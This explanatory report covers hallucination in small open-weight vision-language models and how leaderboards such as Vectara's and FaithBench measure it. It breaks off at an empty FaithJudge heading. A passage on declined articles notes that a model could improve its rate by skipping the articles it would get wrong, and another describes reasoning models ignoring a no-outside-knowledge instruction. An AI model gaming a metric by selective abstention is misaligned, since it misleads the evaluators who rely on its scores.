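# Hallucination rates of small open-weight vision-language models and how leaderboards measure them

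## What these models are and what a hallucination rate counts

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text as input and writes text. People use VLMs to describe photographs, read receipts and answer questions about charts, and most can also work from text alone. Anyone can download and run an open-weight VLM, because its parameters (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) are public. Small VLMs, which here means those with up to about 12 billion parameters, can run on a laptop or even a phone. Liquid AI reports in its August 2026 announcement, *LFM2.5-VL-3B*, that the 3.1-billion-parameter model uses about 3 GB of memory and runs at 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second on a Galaxy S26 Ultra.

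Small VLMs, like larger models, sometimes hallucinate, meaning they write a statement that its reference contradicts or does not support. The reference may be a document, an image or facts about the world. Research on VLMs often uses the word more narrowly. *SycoPhantasy* (Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai, 2026) reserves it for content that has no grounding in the image. A hallucination rate is the share of a set of outputs that a judge labels as hallucinated, where the judge may be a person, a fixed rule or another model. The outputs differ by leaderboard. Vectara's come from summarizing texts, AA-Omniscience's from answering factual questions, and POPE's from answering yes-or-no questions about what is in a photograph. People quote all three results as hallucination scores, but a small VLM can do well on one and badly on another.

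### How a VLM turns a picture into an answer

Most VLMs consist of an image encoder, a connector and a language model, according to *Stateful Visual Encoders for Vision-Language Models* (2026). *AMALIA-VL* (2026) describes a European Portuguese model built largely from standard parts. Its encoder, SigLIP 2, takes a square image 384 pixels wide and divides it into 576 patches (24 × 24), each 16 pixels wide. It turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that describes the patch in context. Most photographs are larger than 384 pixels wide, so the software cuts them into tiles, encodes each tile, and adds a shrunken copy of the whole picture to preserve the overall scene. The connector, a small two-layer network, converts each image vector into the format that the language model uses for words.

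The language model then receives one sequence, made of the converted image vectors and the question. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. Write Z for the image vectors, q for the question and y₁, y₂, … for the tokens of the answer. Each step draws from

P(yₜ | Z, q, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

and the picture enters only through Z. In the basic design, no later step compares the finished sentence with the photograph.

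Habits learned from text can override the image. The language model is trained on a great deal of text, and Liquid AI says it pre-trained its 3B model on about 34 trillion tokens. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) freezes a text-only model and trains only the connector, so its language model never trains on images. Such models have strong expectations about how a sentence on a market stall continues after "oranges, lemons and a set of", and "scales" is a good guess. Clear evidence in the image vectors of what lies beside the lemons can outweigh that guess. If the object is small, dark or half hidden, the text has more influence, and the model may write "scales" whether or not there are any. The word then becomes part of the text the model continues from, so the next sentence may describe what the scales are weighing.

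Erol (2026), in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, calls this failure "prior bias", meaning a plausible answer that fits the usual scene regardless of what the image shows. The "blind" control in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* can show how well a model scores on prior expectations alone. The researchers ask the same questions with and without the image and calculate the difference in accuracy; a small difference means the image contributed little to the score.

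Small models may be more prone to hallucination. *Free the Language Model From the Vision Encoder* (2026) argues that as the language model shrinks, its use of the image and its reasoning degrade together, because the same weights do both jobs. The paper uses this claim to support its proposal to separate the two jobs, so it is more an argument than a measurement. Erol's results are consistent with the claim but don't settle it. When Erol asked whether an object that was in the photograph was absent, SmolVLM2-500M wrongly answered "yes" every time on one set of everyday photographs, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B did so 14% of the time. Answering "yes" by reflex looks like a habit learned from text, but it could equally be trouble with negation. The two models also differ in architecture and numerical precision, so size may not explain the gap.

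A model's vision components also affect its performance, independently of the language model. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026), a benchmark of questions about living things, includes three models that use the same language model, Qwen3-8B, with different vision encoders. One of them, Molmo2-8B, scores highest of the 18 open-weight models tested at locating markers and telling left from right. The paper attributes this to the vision components, which seems mostly right, although the three teams also trained their models on different data.

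Gemma 4 12B replaces the standard image encoder with a single matrix multiplication, plus some position information and rescaling, and leaves the visual processing to the language model, according to Google's *Introducing Gemma 4 12B*. It came first at judging relative distance in the biology benchmark, so the lack of an encoder is not by itself a reason to expect more hallucination.

### Which models are current

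Developers' size labels can understate a model's total parameter count. The "E" in Gemma 4's E2B and E4B stands for "effective" parameters, and Google DeepMind's model card lists E2B at 2.3 billion effective parameters and 5.1 billion in total. Liquid AI's comparison table lists E2B at 5.1 billion, next to models that have "2B" in their names and about 2.4 billion parameters.

Alibaba's newest releases mostly fall outside the small range. The release log of Qwen, Alibaba's model family, dates its four small Qwen3.5 models to March 2026, and the later open models in the log, which runs to mid-August, start at 27 billion parameters. TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) reports a further release on 4 December. That model's total of 35 billion parameters puts it well above the small range, though it activates only about 3 billion of them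 for each token. Activating fewer parameters reduces computation, but all 35 billion must still be held in memory. They take 70 GB at the usual two bytes per parameter. Storing each parameter in four bits instead, a form of quantisation, reduces this to about 17.5 GB.

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released Molmo 3 the same week, in two small sizes. Ai2 found that the 8B version beats OpenAI's far larger GPT-6 Astra on 11 of 13 visual abilities, according to 智东西's *8B模型，11项视觉能力超GPT-6 Astra，化身看猫神器* (2026), a Chinese technology news report. The new abilities include estimating depth and finding the same point from different viewpoints. These results don't show how often the model invents things when it writes a description.

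| Family and developer | Small models | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, Alibaba | 0.8B, 2B, 4B, 9B | Qwen |
| Gemma 4, Google DeepMind | E2B, E4B, 12B | Google DeepMind |
| InternVL3.5, Shanghai AI Laboratory | 2B, 4B, 8B | Liquid AI; *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* |
| MiniCPM-V 4.5, OpenBMB | 8B | Shah and colleagues |
| LFM2.5-VL, Liquid AI | 450M, 1.6B, 3B | Liquid AI |
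| SmolVLM2, Hugging Face | 500M | Erol |
| Molmo 3, Ai2 | 4B, 8B | 智东西 |

### Three things to check an answer against

A photograph of a street stall shows crates of oranges and lemons under a green awning, with nobody behind the counter. A user could make three different requests to a VLM about it, and each answer would need a different check.

The user might paste in the market's notice, which lists the stall's hours as Saturdays from 7 to 1, and ask for a summary. If the model writes that the stall opens every morning, it contradicts the document. If the user asks for a description of the photo and the model mentions a woman in an apron serving customers when no such woman is in it, the model contradicts the image. This is object hallucination, which means mentioning or affirming something that is not in the picture. If the user asks where sweet oranges first came from and the model answers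 Florida, it contradicts the facts of the world, since they came from Asia. Neither the photo nor the notice would reveal that mistake.

Faithfulness is agreement with the document or image the model was given, and factuality is agreement with the facts of the world. An answer can have either without the other. Suppose the notice says that the stall has traded since 1950, but the true year is 1970. A summary that repeats 1950 is faithful but false. If the summary adds that lemons contain vitamin C, that claim is true but unfaithful, because the notice doesn't mention it, and a strict judge would mark it as a hallucination. The same distinction applies to images. If someone edits the photo to make the oranges blue, the faithful answer to "what colour is the fruit?" is blue. HallusionBench includes altered images because they make what the model is shown conflict with what it has learned.

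Factuality depends most on what the model stored in training. Closed-book questions test this by requiring the model to answer from memory, without documents or search. Google DeepMind warns in its model card that Gemma models "are not knowledge bases" and may produce incorrect or outdated statements, and gives January 2025 as the cutoff for their pre-training data. Some questions about images need both kinds of check. To say where the fruit in a photo comes from, a model must recognise the fruit and recall its origin, and a wrong answer alone does not show which step failed.

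### Taking a rate apart

Suppose a researcher measures a small VLM's hallucination rate with photographs of 100 street stalls. The photographs are the items, and their selection affects the rate. If every stall looks typical, a model that relies on how stalls usually look will mostly be right. Including a few unusual stalls, such as ones that sell fruit from a bathtub, would expose more errors.

Model rankings also depend on the task. Liquid AI lists two benchmarks under "Hallucination", POPE and HallusionBench, with higher scores better on both. Its own 3B model scores higher than Gemma 4 E4B on POPE (88.7 to 86.9) but lower on HallusionBench (47.2 to 49.8). Neither benchmark's score is a hallucination rate, and subtracting it from 100 does not give one. Liquid AI's POPE figure, for example, is an F1 score, which penalizes missed objects as well as invented ones.

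The harness (the software that prompts the model, reads its answers and computes the score) adds further settings. Gemma 4 can represent an image with anywhere from 70 to 1,120 tokens, and Google DeepMind advises the higher settings for small text, such as the stall's price labels. Google DeepMind also recommends a sampling temperature of 1.0, which makes the choice of each token partly random, so the same photo may produce an answer with no hallucination on one run and a hallucinated one on the next. Shah and colleagues set the temperature to 0, so the software always picks the most probable token.

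The judge decides which outputs count as wrong, so a lenient judge can hide a real difference between models. Erol counted a caption as correct if it shared one content word of at least three letters with a human-written caption. Under that rule, "a man juggling oranges on a beach" counts as a correct caption for the stall. The 500-million-parameter model scored 1.2 percentage points higher than the 7B model on captions but 7.8 points lower on short-answer questions. Erol warns against taking the caption result as evidence that the two models are equally good.

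The numerator depends on what the judge counts as a hallucination, which may be only invented objects or may also include wrong colours, numbers and places. CHAIR, a measure for captions, checks only objects, so it would not penalise a caption that calls the green awning red.

The denominator is the set of items over which a researcher calculates the rate. It is closely tied to the treatment of abstentions, where a model declines to answer or says that it does not know. In an invented example, two models each receive 100 questions. Model A answers 60, gets 12 of them wrong and declines the other 40. Model B answers all 100 and gets 15 wrong. Their answer rates, the shares of questions with a usable answer, are 60% and 100%.

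| Wrong answers as a share of | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| all 100 questions | 12% | 15% |
| questions answered | 20% | 15% |
| questions not answered correctly | 23% | 100% |

Every figure in the table could reasonably be called a "hallucination rate". The last row measures how often a model answers wrongly when it lacks the right answer. Model B scores 100% on this measure, although it gave 85 correct answers and Model A gave only 48. The rate also depends on how unusable output is treated. Shah and colleagues exclude responses from which they cannot extract a score and reasoning. This is reasonable, but small models may well produce more of these responses, and excluded responses don't count towards a model's hallucination rate.

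### Per answer or per statement

A description or summary usually contains several statements, so the researcher has to choose what to count. For example, one description of the stall might make 20 statements, 4 of them wrong, and another might make 2, both right. The share of descriptions with an error is 1 in 2, or 50%, while the share of statements that are wrong is 4 in 22, or 18%. Averaging the two descriptions' error rates, 20% and 0%, gives 10%. The number of statements also depends partly on the judge, who could count "two crates of ripe oranges" as one statement or three.

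A rate per answer rises with length even when the model is no less careful. Let each statement be wrong with probability p, and let the errors be independent. A single statement is right with probability 1 − p, all n statements are right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and so the answer contains at least one error with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With an error rate of p = 2% per statement, about 10% of 5-statement answers and 33% of 20-statement answers would contain at least one error. A model with a 4% error rate per statement that stops after 5 statements would have a rate per answer of about 18%, so it would rank well ahead of the more accurate model that writes 20. A model that describes every photo as "a street stall" would get a nearly perfect score on these 100 items but be of little use.

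Real errors are probably not independent. A model that invents a seller is likely to invent her apron and her customers too, so its errors are concentrated in fewer answers. For answers of 20 statements, each with a 2% chance of error, the share of answers containing an error could range from 2%, if an answer with any error has every statement wrong, to 40%, if no answer has more than one error. Independence gives 33%, towards the top of that range, so the formula overstates the effect of length for a model whose errors cluster.

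## Vectara's leaderboard, which checks summaries of text

For its leaderboard, Vectara gives each model the same texts, asks for a summary of each, and publishes the share of summaries that its own classifier, HHEM, marks as unsupported by the text. The company has tracked models this way since 2023, according to Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), several of whom work there. It also sells hallucination detection, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. The August 2025 table in its public code repository, *hallucination-leaderboard*, covers more than 40 models with 12 billion parameters or fewer, including five VLMs.

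### From a text to a rate

The software pastes each passage into a fixed prompt. Under Vectara's current prompt, the model must summarize using only the passage, without making inferences or using prior knowledge. It must keep the passage's tone, use no more than 20% of its length, and write nothing besides the summary. If the passage is missing, unreadable, irrelevant or insufficient, the model should reply only "I am unable to summarize this text." This fixed wording makes it easy for a program to recognise a refusal.

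HHEM is a classifier that Vectara trained only to judge whether a text supports its summary, using public datasets from research on factual consistency. It takes the text and the summary and returns a score between 0 and 1, where a higher score means better support. Even a true addition, such as the remark about vitamin C in a summary of the market notice, should lower the score. Vectara counts any summary that scores below 0.5 as hallucinated. Vectara's *HHEM 2.1* reports that this version detects hallucinations better than GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. Both are old models now, and Tamber and colleagues acknowledge that current detectors have limitations.

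Vectara computes the hallucination rate only over the texts that a model summarized, and publishes the model's answer rate alongside it.

The cut-off at 0.5 discards a lot of information, since a summary that scores 0.51 counts the same as one that scores 0.99. *Hallucination Detection and Evaluation of Large Language Model* (2025) keeps more of it by plotting, for each model, the share of summaries that score at or below each possible HHEM value. Vectara's rate is the height of that curve just below 0.5. Two models can have the same rate but very different curves elsewhere, for instance if nearly all of one model's clean summaries score just above 0.5.

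HHEM also gives each summary a single score, so a model's hallucination rate depends partly on the length of its summaries. The leaderboard publishes each model's average summary length, which allows a rough check of this effect. Between versions 3.0 and 3.2 of IBM's Granite, the 8B model's average summary grew from 74 to 120 words and its rate rose from 6.5% to 8.7%. If the chance of an error per word had stayed constant and errors were independent, the extra length alone would have raised the rate to about 10%, so the newer 8B model probably made no more errors per word. Length does not fully explain the 2B model's increase. Its summaries grew from 82 to 118 words, which would have raised its rate from 8.8% to about 12% under the same assumptions, but the actual rate was 16.5%.

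The hallucination rate doesn't measure whether a summary covers the main points, and exceeding the length limit doesn't in itself count as a hallucination. Short summaries can still contain hallucinations. Google's old Flan-T5-large averaged only 21 words per summary but had a rate of 18.3%.

Vectara sensibly tests models on summaries, which can be checked against their source text. It is hard to tell where a model's answer to an arbitrary question came from, because nobody outside its developer knows exactly what it learned in training. HHEM checks only faithfulness to the source, however, so a model that corrects a mistake in the source may score worse than one that copies it. This makes Vectara's claim that the task is "a good analogue to determine how truthful the models are overall" doubtful. The result is more relevant to retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where software looks up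 documents and passes them to a model to answer from, because there too the model is supposed to stick to the text.

### Why the rates rose in November 2025

Until late 2025 the board used 1,000 short documents, mostly news stories from CNN and the Daily Mail. By August the top 25 models all had hallucination rates between 0.6% and 1.9%, a spread of about 13 summaries in a thousand. GPT-3.5-Turbo was in that group at 1.9%, ahead of OpenAI's much more capable o1 at 2.4%. Despite this ranking, the test may still have been measuring something real about summaries, but it could do little to separate good models.

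In November 2025 Vectara moved to a new set of 7,731 articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens, covering ten fields that include law, medicine, finance and sport. Vectara classes 3,792 of them as low complexity and 3,939 as high. Its low-complexity example is a first-person news feature about panic attacks. Its high-complexity example is a passage from a chip's reference manual that explains how the voltages on 16 pins determine how the device starts up. Pins 0 to 4 set the order in which it tries different boot methods, pins 8 and 9 choose an Ethernet mode in some cases, and pins 5 to 7 have no function but need a particular connection. A summary could easily swap two of these pin ranges and still read well.

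Most rates went up, but by very different amounts. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b went from 2.4% in August to more than 10%, and xAI's Grok-4 went from 4.8% to more than 10%. Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite rose only from 2.9% to 3.3%, which put it first. Gemma 3 12B, a small VLM, went from 2.8% in August 2025 to 4.4% in Vectara's table of March 2026.

Vectara attributes the rise to longer and more difficult articles. Its results within the new set support this, with consistently higher rates on complex articles and generally higher rates on long ones. However, part of the length effect may come from longer summaries. Articles range from 50 to 24,000 words, according to DEV.co's *hallucination-leaderboard*, a software agency's profile of the repository. The 20% rule therefore allows summaries of up to 10 words for the shortest article and up to 4,800 for the longest.

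Vectara also rewrote the prompt and replaced the judge. The August 2025 table uses HHEM-2.1, while DEV.co lists HHEM-2.3 for the board as of May 2026. The difference between a model's old and new rates therefore reflects changes in the texts, the prompt and the judge, so a 3% rate on the old board does not contradict a 5% rate on the new one.

Revisions like these can reverse a ranking. On an early version of the board, Intel's 7B model Neural-Chat had a hallucination rate of 2.8% and GPT-4 had 3%, a result featured in *Do Smaller Models Hallucinate More?*, a Vectara article that Intel republished. In August 2025, Neural-Chat was at 2.6% and GPT-4 at 1.8%. Vectara had switched from HHEM-1.0 to HHEM-2.1 by then, which may explain the reversal, although OpenAI could also have changed the model behind its service.

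Vectara keeps the new articles private so that developers can't tune their models to them, but this also prevents outsiders from repeating the test. Anyone can run HHEM-2.1-Open, the open version of the judge, on their own documents, though the rates may well differ from the published ones.

### What small models scored

Vectara's limit for a small model is 32 billion parameters, compared with 12 billion in this report, so its list of the best small models can include some that would not fit on an ordinary laptop. The table below shows some models from the August 2025 board that are within the 12-billion limit. Each summarized at least 99.9% of the documents.

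| Model | Accepts images | Hallucination rate | Average summary (words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B-Chat | no | 1.3% | 58 |
| Qwen3-4B | no | 2.7% | 88 |
| Gemma 3 12B | yes | 2.8% | 70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | no | 2.8% | 71 |
| Qwen3-8B | no | 3.0% | 78 |
| Gemma 3 4B | yes | 3.7% | 64 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | no | 3.7% | 65 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | yes | 4.2% | 74 |
| Gemma 3 1B | no | 5.3% | 58 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | no | 5.4% | 71 |
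| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | yes | 5.5% | 67 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | no | 7.9% | 72 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | yes | 8.3% | 82 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | no | 20.7% | 72 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | no | 25.2% | 73 |

Several of these small models had lower hallucination rates than far larger ones. Gemma 3 4B had a rate of 3.7%, compared with 3.9% for Llama 3.1 405B and 4.8% for Claude-4-Opus. That makes it a respectable summarizer of short news stories, though not necessarily a better model in general. The documents were easy enough that most of these models made few errors.

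Size matters most among the smallest models. Qwen2.5's rate falls from 25.2% at 0.5 billion parameters to 15.8% at 1.5 billion, 7.0% at 3 billion and 2.8% at 7 billion. The 14B and 72B versions did slightly worse, at 4.2% and 4.3%. *Hallucination Detection and Evaluation of Large Language Model* reports a similar pattern, in which models of seven to nine billion parameters consistently did better than smaller ones. However, it found a less regular pattern across the 0.5B, 1.5B and 3B versions of Qwen2.5, and suggests that the 1.5B model may be less stable. Vectara's rates for the same three models fall steadily, so the irregularity may depend on the texts used.

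The generation of a model can matter more than its size. Qwen3-0.6B had a rate of 3.7%, about a seventh of the rate for Qwen2.5-0.5B, which is nearly as big. Google's 2B model went from 27.8% in Gemma 1.1 to 7.0% in Gemma 2, and the smaller Gemma 3 1B reached 5.3%. Newer models aren't always better, as the Granite results showed, but the rate for an old 2B model is not a reliable guide to 2B models in general. The August table predates Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4.

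Settings differ between models too. Vectara set the temperature to 0 on the old board, and it ran the Qwen3 models with their "thinking" mode off. Its low rates for Qwen3 models, including Qwen3-4B, therefore don't cover use with thinking on.

### VLMs take the test without images

The prompt includes a passage of text but no image, and HHEM compares the model's summary with that passage. When Gemma 3 12B or Qwen2-VL-7B is tested this way, its image encoder and connector are unused and only the language model runs. The language model receives no image vectors that it could misinterpret or ignore, so the test can't detect object hallucination.

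Llama 3.2 11B Vision appears to be Llama 3.1 8B with image-processing layers added and the text weights left unchanged. If so, the two models should have the same hallucination rate on a text-only test. Their rates were nearly identical, at 5.5% for the vision model and 5.4% for the text model.

Matching rates would not prove that the text weights are the same, since Vectara also lists 5.5% for DeepSeek-V3.1, a much bigger and unrelated model. The two Llamas also wrote different summaries, averaging 67 words for the vision model and 71 for the text model. At a temperature of 0, identical weights in an identical setup should produce the same or nearly the same text, but these setups differed. Vectara ran the 8B text model from the weights on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and reached the vision model through a hosting company, Together AI, under a name ending in "Turbo". Hosts often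 change a model's numerical precision or prompt template, and either change could alter the wording.

In the larger Llama pair, Llama 3.2 90B Vision, again run through Together AI, had a rate of 4.3%, while Llama 3.1 70B, run from downloaded weights, had 5.0%. If those two also share their text weights, the setup alone caused the difference of 0.7 points, or about seven summaries in a thousand. Gaps of that size between other models on the old board are therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

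Vectara's hallucination rate helps someone choose a small VLM for summarizing text. Its test is roughly equivalent to pasting the words of the market notice into the model. It doesn't cover photographing the notice, because the model must then read the sign first and might misread the opening hours. A low rate is also no reason to trust the model's answer when a user asks what is on the stall.

### Articles that a model declines

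Since declined articles drop out of the rate, a model can improve its rate by declining the ones it would have got wrong. Vectara points this out itself and publishes the answer rate for that reason. Its March 2026 table has a good example. Microsoft's Phi-4, a text-only model with 14 billion parameters, had a hallucination rate of 3.7% and an answer rate of 80.7%. Gemma 3 12B had a hallucination rate of 4.4% and an answer rate of 97.4%. Phi-4 ranks higher on hallucination, but the share of all articles that received a clean summary is

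answer rate × (1 − hallucination rate)

which gives 0.807 × 0.963 = 0.777 for Phi-4 and 0.974 × 0.956 = 0.931 for Gemma.

| Out of 100 articles | Phi-4 | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| clean summary | 77.7 | 93.1 |
| hallucinated summary | 3.0 | 4.3 |
| no summary | 19.3 | 2.6 |

Gemma produces about 15 more hallucination-free summaries per 100 articles than Phi-4, but also one or two more hallucinated ones. Which model is better depends on how much a missing summary matters. A newsroom that needs a summary of every story would prefer Gemma. Someone who reads the articles a model declines to summarize in full anyway, and for whom an invented detail would do serious harm, might reasonably prefer Phi-4.

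It is also unclear whether Phi-4 is more faithful than Gemma on equal terms, because it left out 19.3% of the articles. If it had attempted those and hallucinated on just over 7% of them, about twice its usual rate, its overall rate would have been 4.4%, the same as Gemma's. The skipped articles could easily be that much harder than the rest, but the published totals don't show whether they are.

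Phi-4's results on the two boards make some selection plausible. On the old board's short documents, it had a hallucination rate of 4.7% and an answer rate of 100%. Rates generally rose on the new articles, but Phi-4's fell, and it gave no answer about a fifth of the time. The new prompt may have contributed, because unlike the old one it includes a sentence the model can use to decline. Some of the articles may also be too long for it. Vectara's chart of the 25 best models includes only those with an answer rate of at least 95%, which would exclude Phi-4 but not Gemma.

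The old board had a different safeguard to keep models from gaining by skipping hard documents. Vectara says it computed all the rates over the 831 of 1,000 documents that every model summarized, because content filters at some companies had blocked harmless documents that contained trigger words. The published figures do not quite fit this description. GPT-4o scored 1.5%, which is impossible with 831 documents, since 12 hallucinated summaries would give 1.4% and 13 would give 1.6%. The number 831 is probably left over from an earlier edition of the board. The choice of which documents to count makes almost no difference for the small models in the August table, because they summarized practically all of them. It can make a large difference on the new board, where each model's rate covers only the articles it summarized.

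### Large reasoning models with high rates

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before answering, and they usually do better on mathematics and programming. On the new leaderboard, many of them did worse than small non-reasoning models. In November 2025, Vectara reported hallucination rates above 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, gpt-oss-120b, Grok-4 and DeepSeek-R1. The newly released Gemini-3-pro had a rate of 13.6%, about three times the 4.4% for Gemma 3 12B in the March 2026 table.

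Vectara had seen something similar earlier that year with two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. On the old documents, the reasoning model R1 had a hallucination rate of 14.3%, compared with 3.9% for its predecessor, V3. Bao, Xu and Mendelevitch found in *DeepSeek-R1 hallucinates more than DeepSeek-V3* that R1 did worse with both HHEM and Google's FACTS method, so a quirk of HHEM is less likely to explain the difference.

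In *Why does Deepseek-R1 hallucinate so much?*, Xu and Mendelevitch found that R1 tends to "overhelp", meaning that it adds correct information that the source doesn't contain. They call these additions benign hallucinations. They also concluded that reasoning did not appear to be the main cause of R1's hallucinations, although a long chain of steps gives a model more opportunities to stray from the text.

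The August 2025 table allows a further check because it includes several models at more than one reasoning level and some closely related pairs.

| Models compared | Less or no reasoning | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 3.9% | 14.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 and R1-0528 (later versions) | 8.0% | 7.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B-Preview | 3.0% | 16.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off and on | 4.4% | 4.5% |
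| o4-mini, low and high effort | 6.8% | 5.1% |
| GPT-5, minimal and high effort | 4.9% | 1.4% |

In comparisons between two settings of one model, more reasoning made no difference or went with a lower hallucination rate. Both large increases were between separately trained models, and one had disappeared by the time DeepSeek updated the pair. This fits Xu and Mendelevitch's view that the problem lies in something else about how developers trained those particular models, and it counts against any simple rule that reasoning causes hallucination in summaries.

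However, all of these comparisons use the old, short documents. GPT-5 at high effort had a rate of 1.4% on those, and GPT-5 was above 10% on the new articles, so whatever raised its rate seems to have come with the longer texts, the new prompt or the new version of HHEM. Overhelping could still be responsible. A long technical article has more places to add an explanation, and the new prompt forbids outside knowledge, so a model that adds it anyway is ignoring an instruction. But the analysis of overhelping concerned R1, and showing that GPT-5 or Gemini-3-pro fails in the same way would require a similar reading of their summaries. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) describes the issue as also unsettled for fact-seeking questions, where DeepSeek reported an improvement for R1 and OpenAI saw more hallucination from o3.

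If overhelping does explain much of the gap, a small model's low hallucination rate may partly reflect how few facts are stored in its parameters, which leaves it less to add to a summary. This is a guess, but a researcher could test it by fact-checking the unsupported statements in each model's summaries. If large models' unsupported statements were mostly true and small models' mostly false, a small model could have a lower hallucination rate and still mislead readers more often.

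## FaithBench and FaithJudge, which test the automatic judges

Vectara's hallucination rates depend on HHEM labelling summaries correctly. FaithBench tests HHEM and other automatic judges against human labels on 750 summaries, most of them difficult cases. Most judges did little better than guessing. Several of the same researchers then built FaithJudge, which gives a language model human-labelled examples. FaithJudge ranks small models quite differently from HHEM.

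### Choosing and labelling the summaries

For *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2025) took passages from Vectara's old leaderboard and summaries of them by ten models from eight families. They usually picked the smallest model in a family's latest generation. Four of the models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Phi-3-mini) are open-weight and within the 12-billion-parameter limit, but none of these four accepts images.

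The passages are short, with a median of 184 words, and some contain details that are easy to confuse. One mentions a song called "Hourglass" by the duo Disclosure and then an album called "Hourglass" by James Taylor. GPT-4o wrongly wrote that the song was on the album.

To find difficult cases, the researchers ran five automatic judges on the summaries: HHEM-2.1-Open, two Google classifiers, and GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-Turbo prompted to act as judges. They kept a passage only if the judges disagreed about at least seven of its ten summaries. After they discarded passages with stray captions, advertisements and other noise, 75 remained.

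Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, then marked and labeled each suspicious stretch of text. At least two people read each summary.

| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | not in the passage, but true or easy to infer | Tesla's Model S costs $79,000 → Tesla makes the Model S |
| Questionable | readers could reasonably disagree | 2 hours 45 minutes late → almost 3 hours late |
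| Unwanted, intrinsic | contradicts the passage | I ate the pizza → I threw it away |
| Unwanted, extrinsic | neither in the passage nor a known fact | I ordered a pizza → it was yummy |

A summary with no marked text is "consistent". Otherwise it takes the worst label given to any part, so one false detail makes the whole summary unwanted. The benign label covers true additions like those DeepSeek-R1 tended to make, and it affects the ranking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ties for third place at 48% when only unwanted hallucinations count, but falls to seventh when questionable and benign ones count too.

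The annotators agreed fairly well on clear cases. Their Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement, was 0.749 for consistent versus unwanted summaries. It fell to 0.679 with benign as a third category, and to 0.582 with questionable as the third category and benign merged into consistent. The annotators first worked alone, when alpha was sometimes as low as 0, and then discussed their differences. The 0.749 appears to have been measured after that discussion, so people working independently would probably agree less.

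Some labels are debatable. A passage from February 2020 reports 77,984 confirmed cases in China and other countries, and a summary calls them cases of "the disease". The annotators marked this wording as unwanted, but it is true and easy to infer, so it would be benign under the paper's definitions.

### Why most judges scored near 50%

Bao and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of hallucinated summaries the judge labels correctly, and specificity is the share of clean summaries it labels correctly. Here, unwanted and questionable summaries count as hallucinated. A judge that guesses, or gives every summary the same label, scores 50%.

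| Judge | Balanced accuracy on FaithBench |
|---|---|
| RAGAS with GPT-4o (checks claims one by one) | 62.3% |
| o1-mini | 61.2% |
| GPT-4o | 56.2% |
| HHEM-2.1 | 55.3% |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 52.0% |
| HHEM-1 | 48.7% |

Most of the judges tested in FaithBench scored near 50%, but the best reached 62.3%, although people sometimes cite the paper as showing that even the best are near 50%. For nine of the 13 judges, more than 70% of the errors were unwanted hallucinations that the judge marked as consistent.

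The researchers chose summaries that the judges disagreed about, which lowers these scores. If five judges disagree about a summary, at least one and at most four of them must be wrong. Their average accuracy on disputed summaries therefore lies between 20% and 80%, and on a three-to-two split it is 40% or 60%, however good the judges are in general. If a judge is right about 95% of 900 undisputed summaries and 55% of 100 disputed ones, its accuracy is 91% overall but only 55% on a benchmark made from the disputed summaries alone. The selection probably lowers scores most for the five judges used to make it, including HHEM-2.1-Open, because their own mistakes helped determine which passages were included.

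The same selection raises the models' measured hallucination rates. Annotators found unwanted hallucinations in 40% of GPT-4o's summaries and 73% of Qwen2.5-7B's, but these percentages are weak evidence of how often either model hallucinates on ordinary text.

In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) ran the judges on four datasets and found that they do better on less contentious summaries. The table shows each judge's balanced accuracy when it assesses a whole summary at once. The three language models all use the same prompt.

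| Judge | AggreFact | RAGTruth | TofuEval (meetings) | FaithBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open (0.1B) | 76.6% | 64.4% | 69.4% | 52.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.8% | 63.7% | 57.1% | 51.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.8% | 67.6% | 69.0% | 53.4% |
| GPT-4o | 80.4% | 85.1% | 81.6% | 62.5% |

HHEM-2.1-Open roughly matches a language model more than 60 times larger. However, it is well behind GPT-4o on RAGTruth, even though its training data included other RAGTruth examples.

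Vectara's blog post *Hallucination Detection* compares the open version of HHEM with HHEM-2.3, the commercial version behind the current leaderboard. HHEM-2.3 caught at least 75.8% of the hallucinated RAGTruth summaries at every passage length, while the open version never caught more than 37.7%. Vectara was testing its own product, but a gap that large is unlikely to be an accident. The open version will probably miss many errors in a small model's summaries.

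More recent language models also agree with people fairly often. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash with human labels on two sets of news summaries. The models matched 86% to 89% of the labels. However, only 18.4% of the summaries in the larger set, SummEval, were hallucinated, so a program that called every summary clean would have matched 81.6% of its labels. The result on the smaller set, QAGS-C, is more convincing, because about half of its summaries were hallucinated and the models still matched 86% and 88% of the labels.

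### How FaithJudge works

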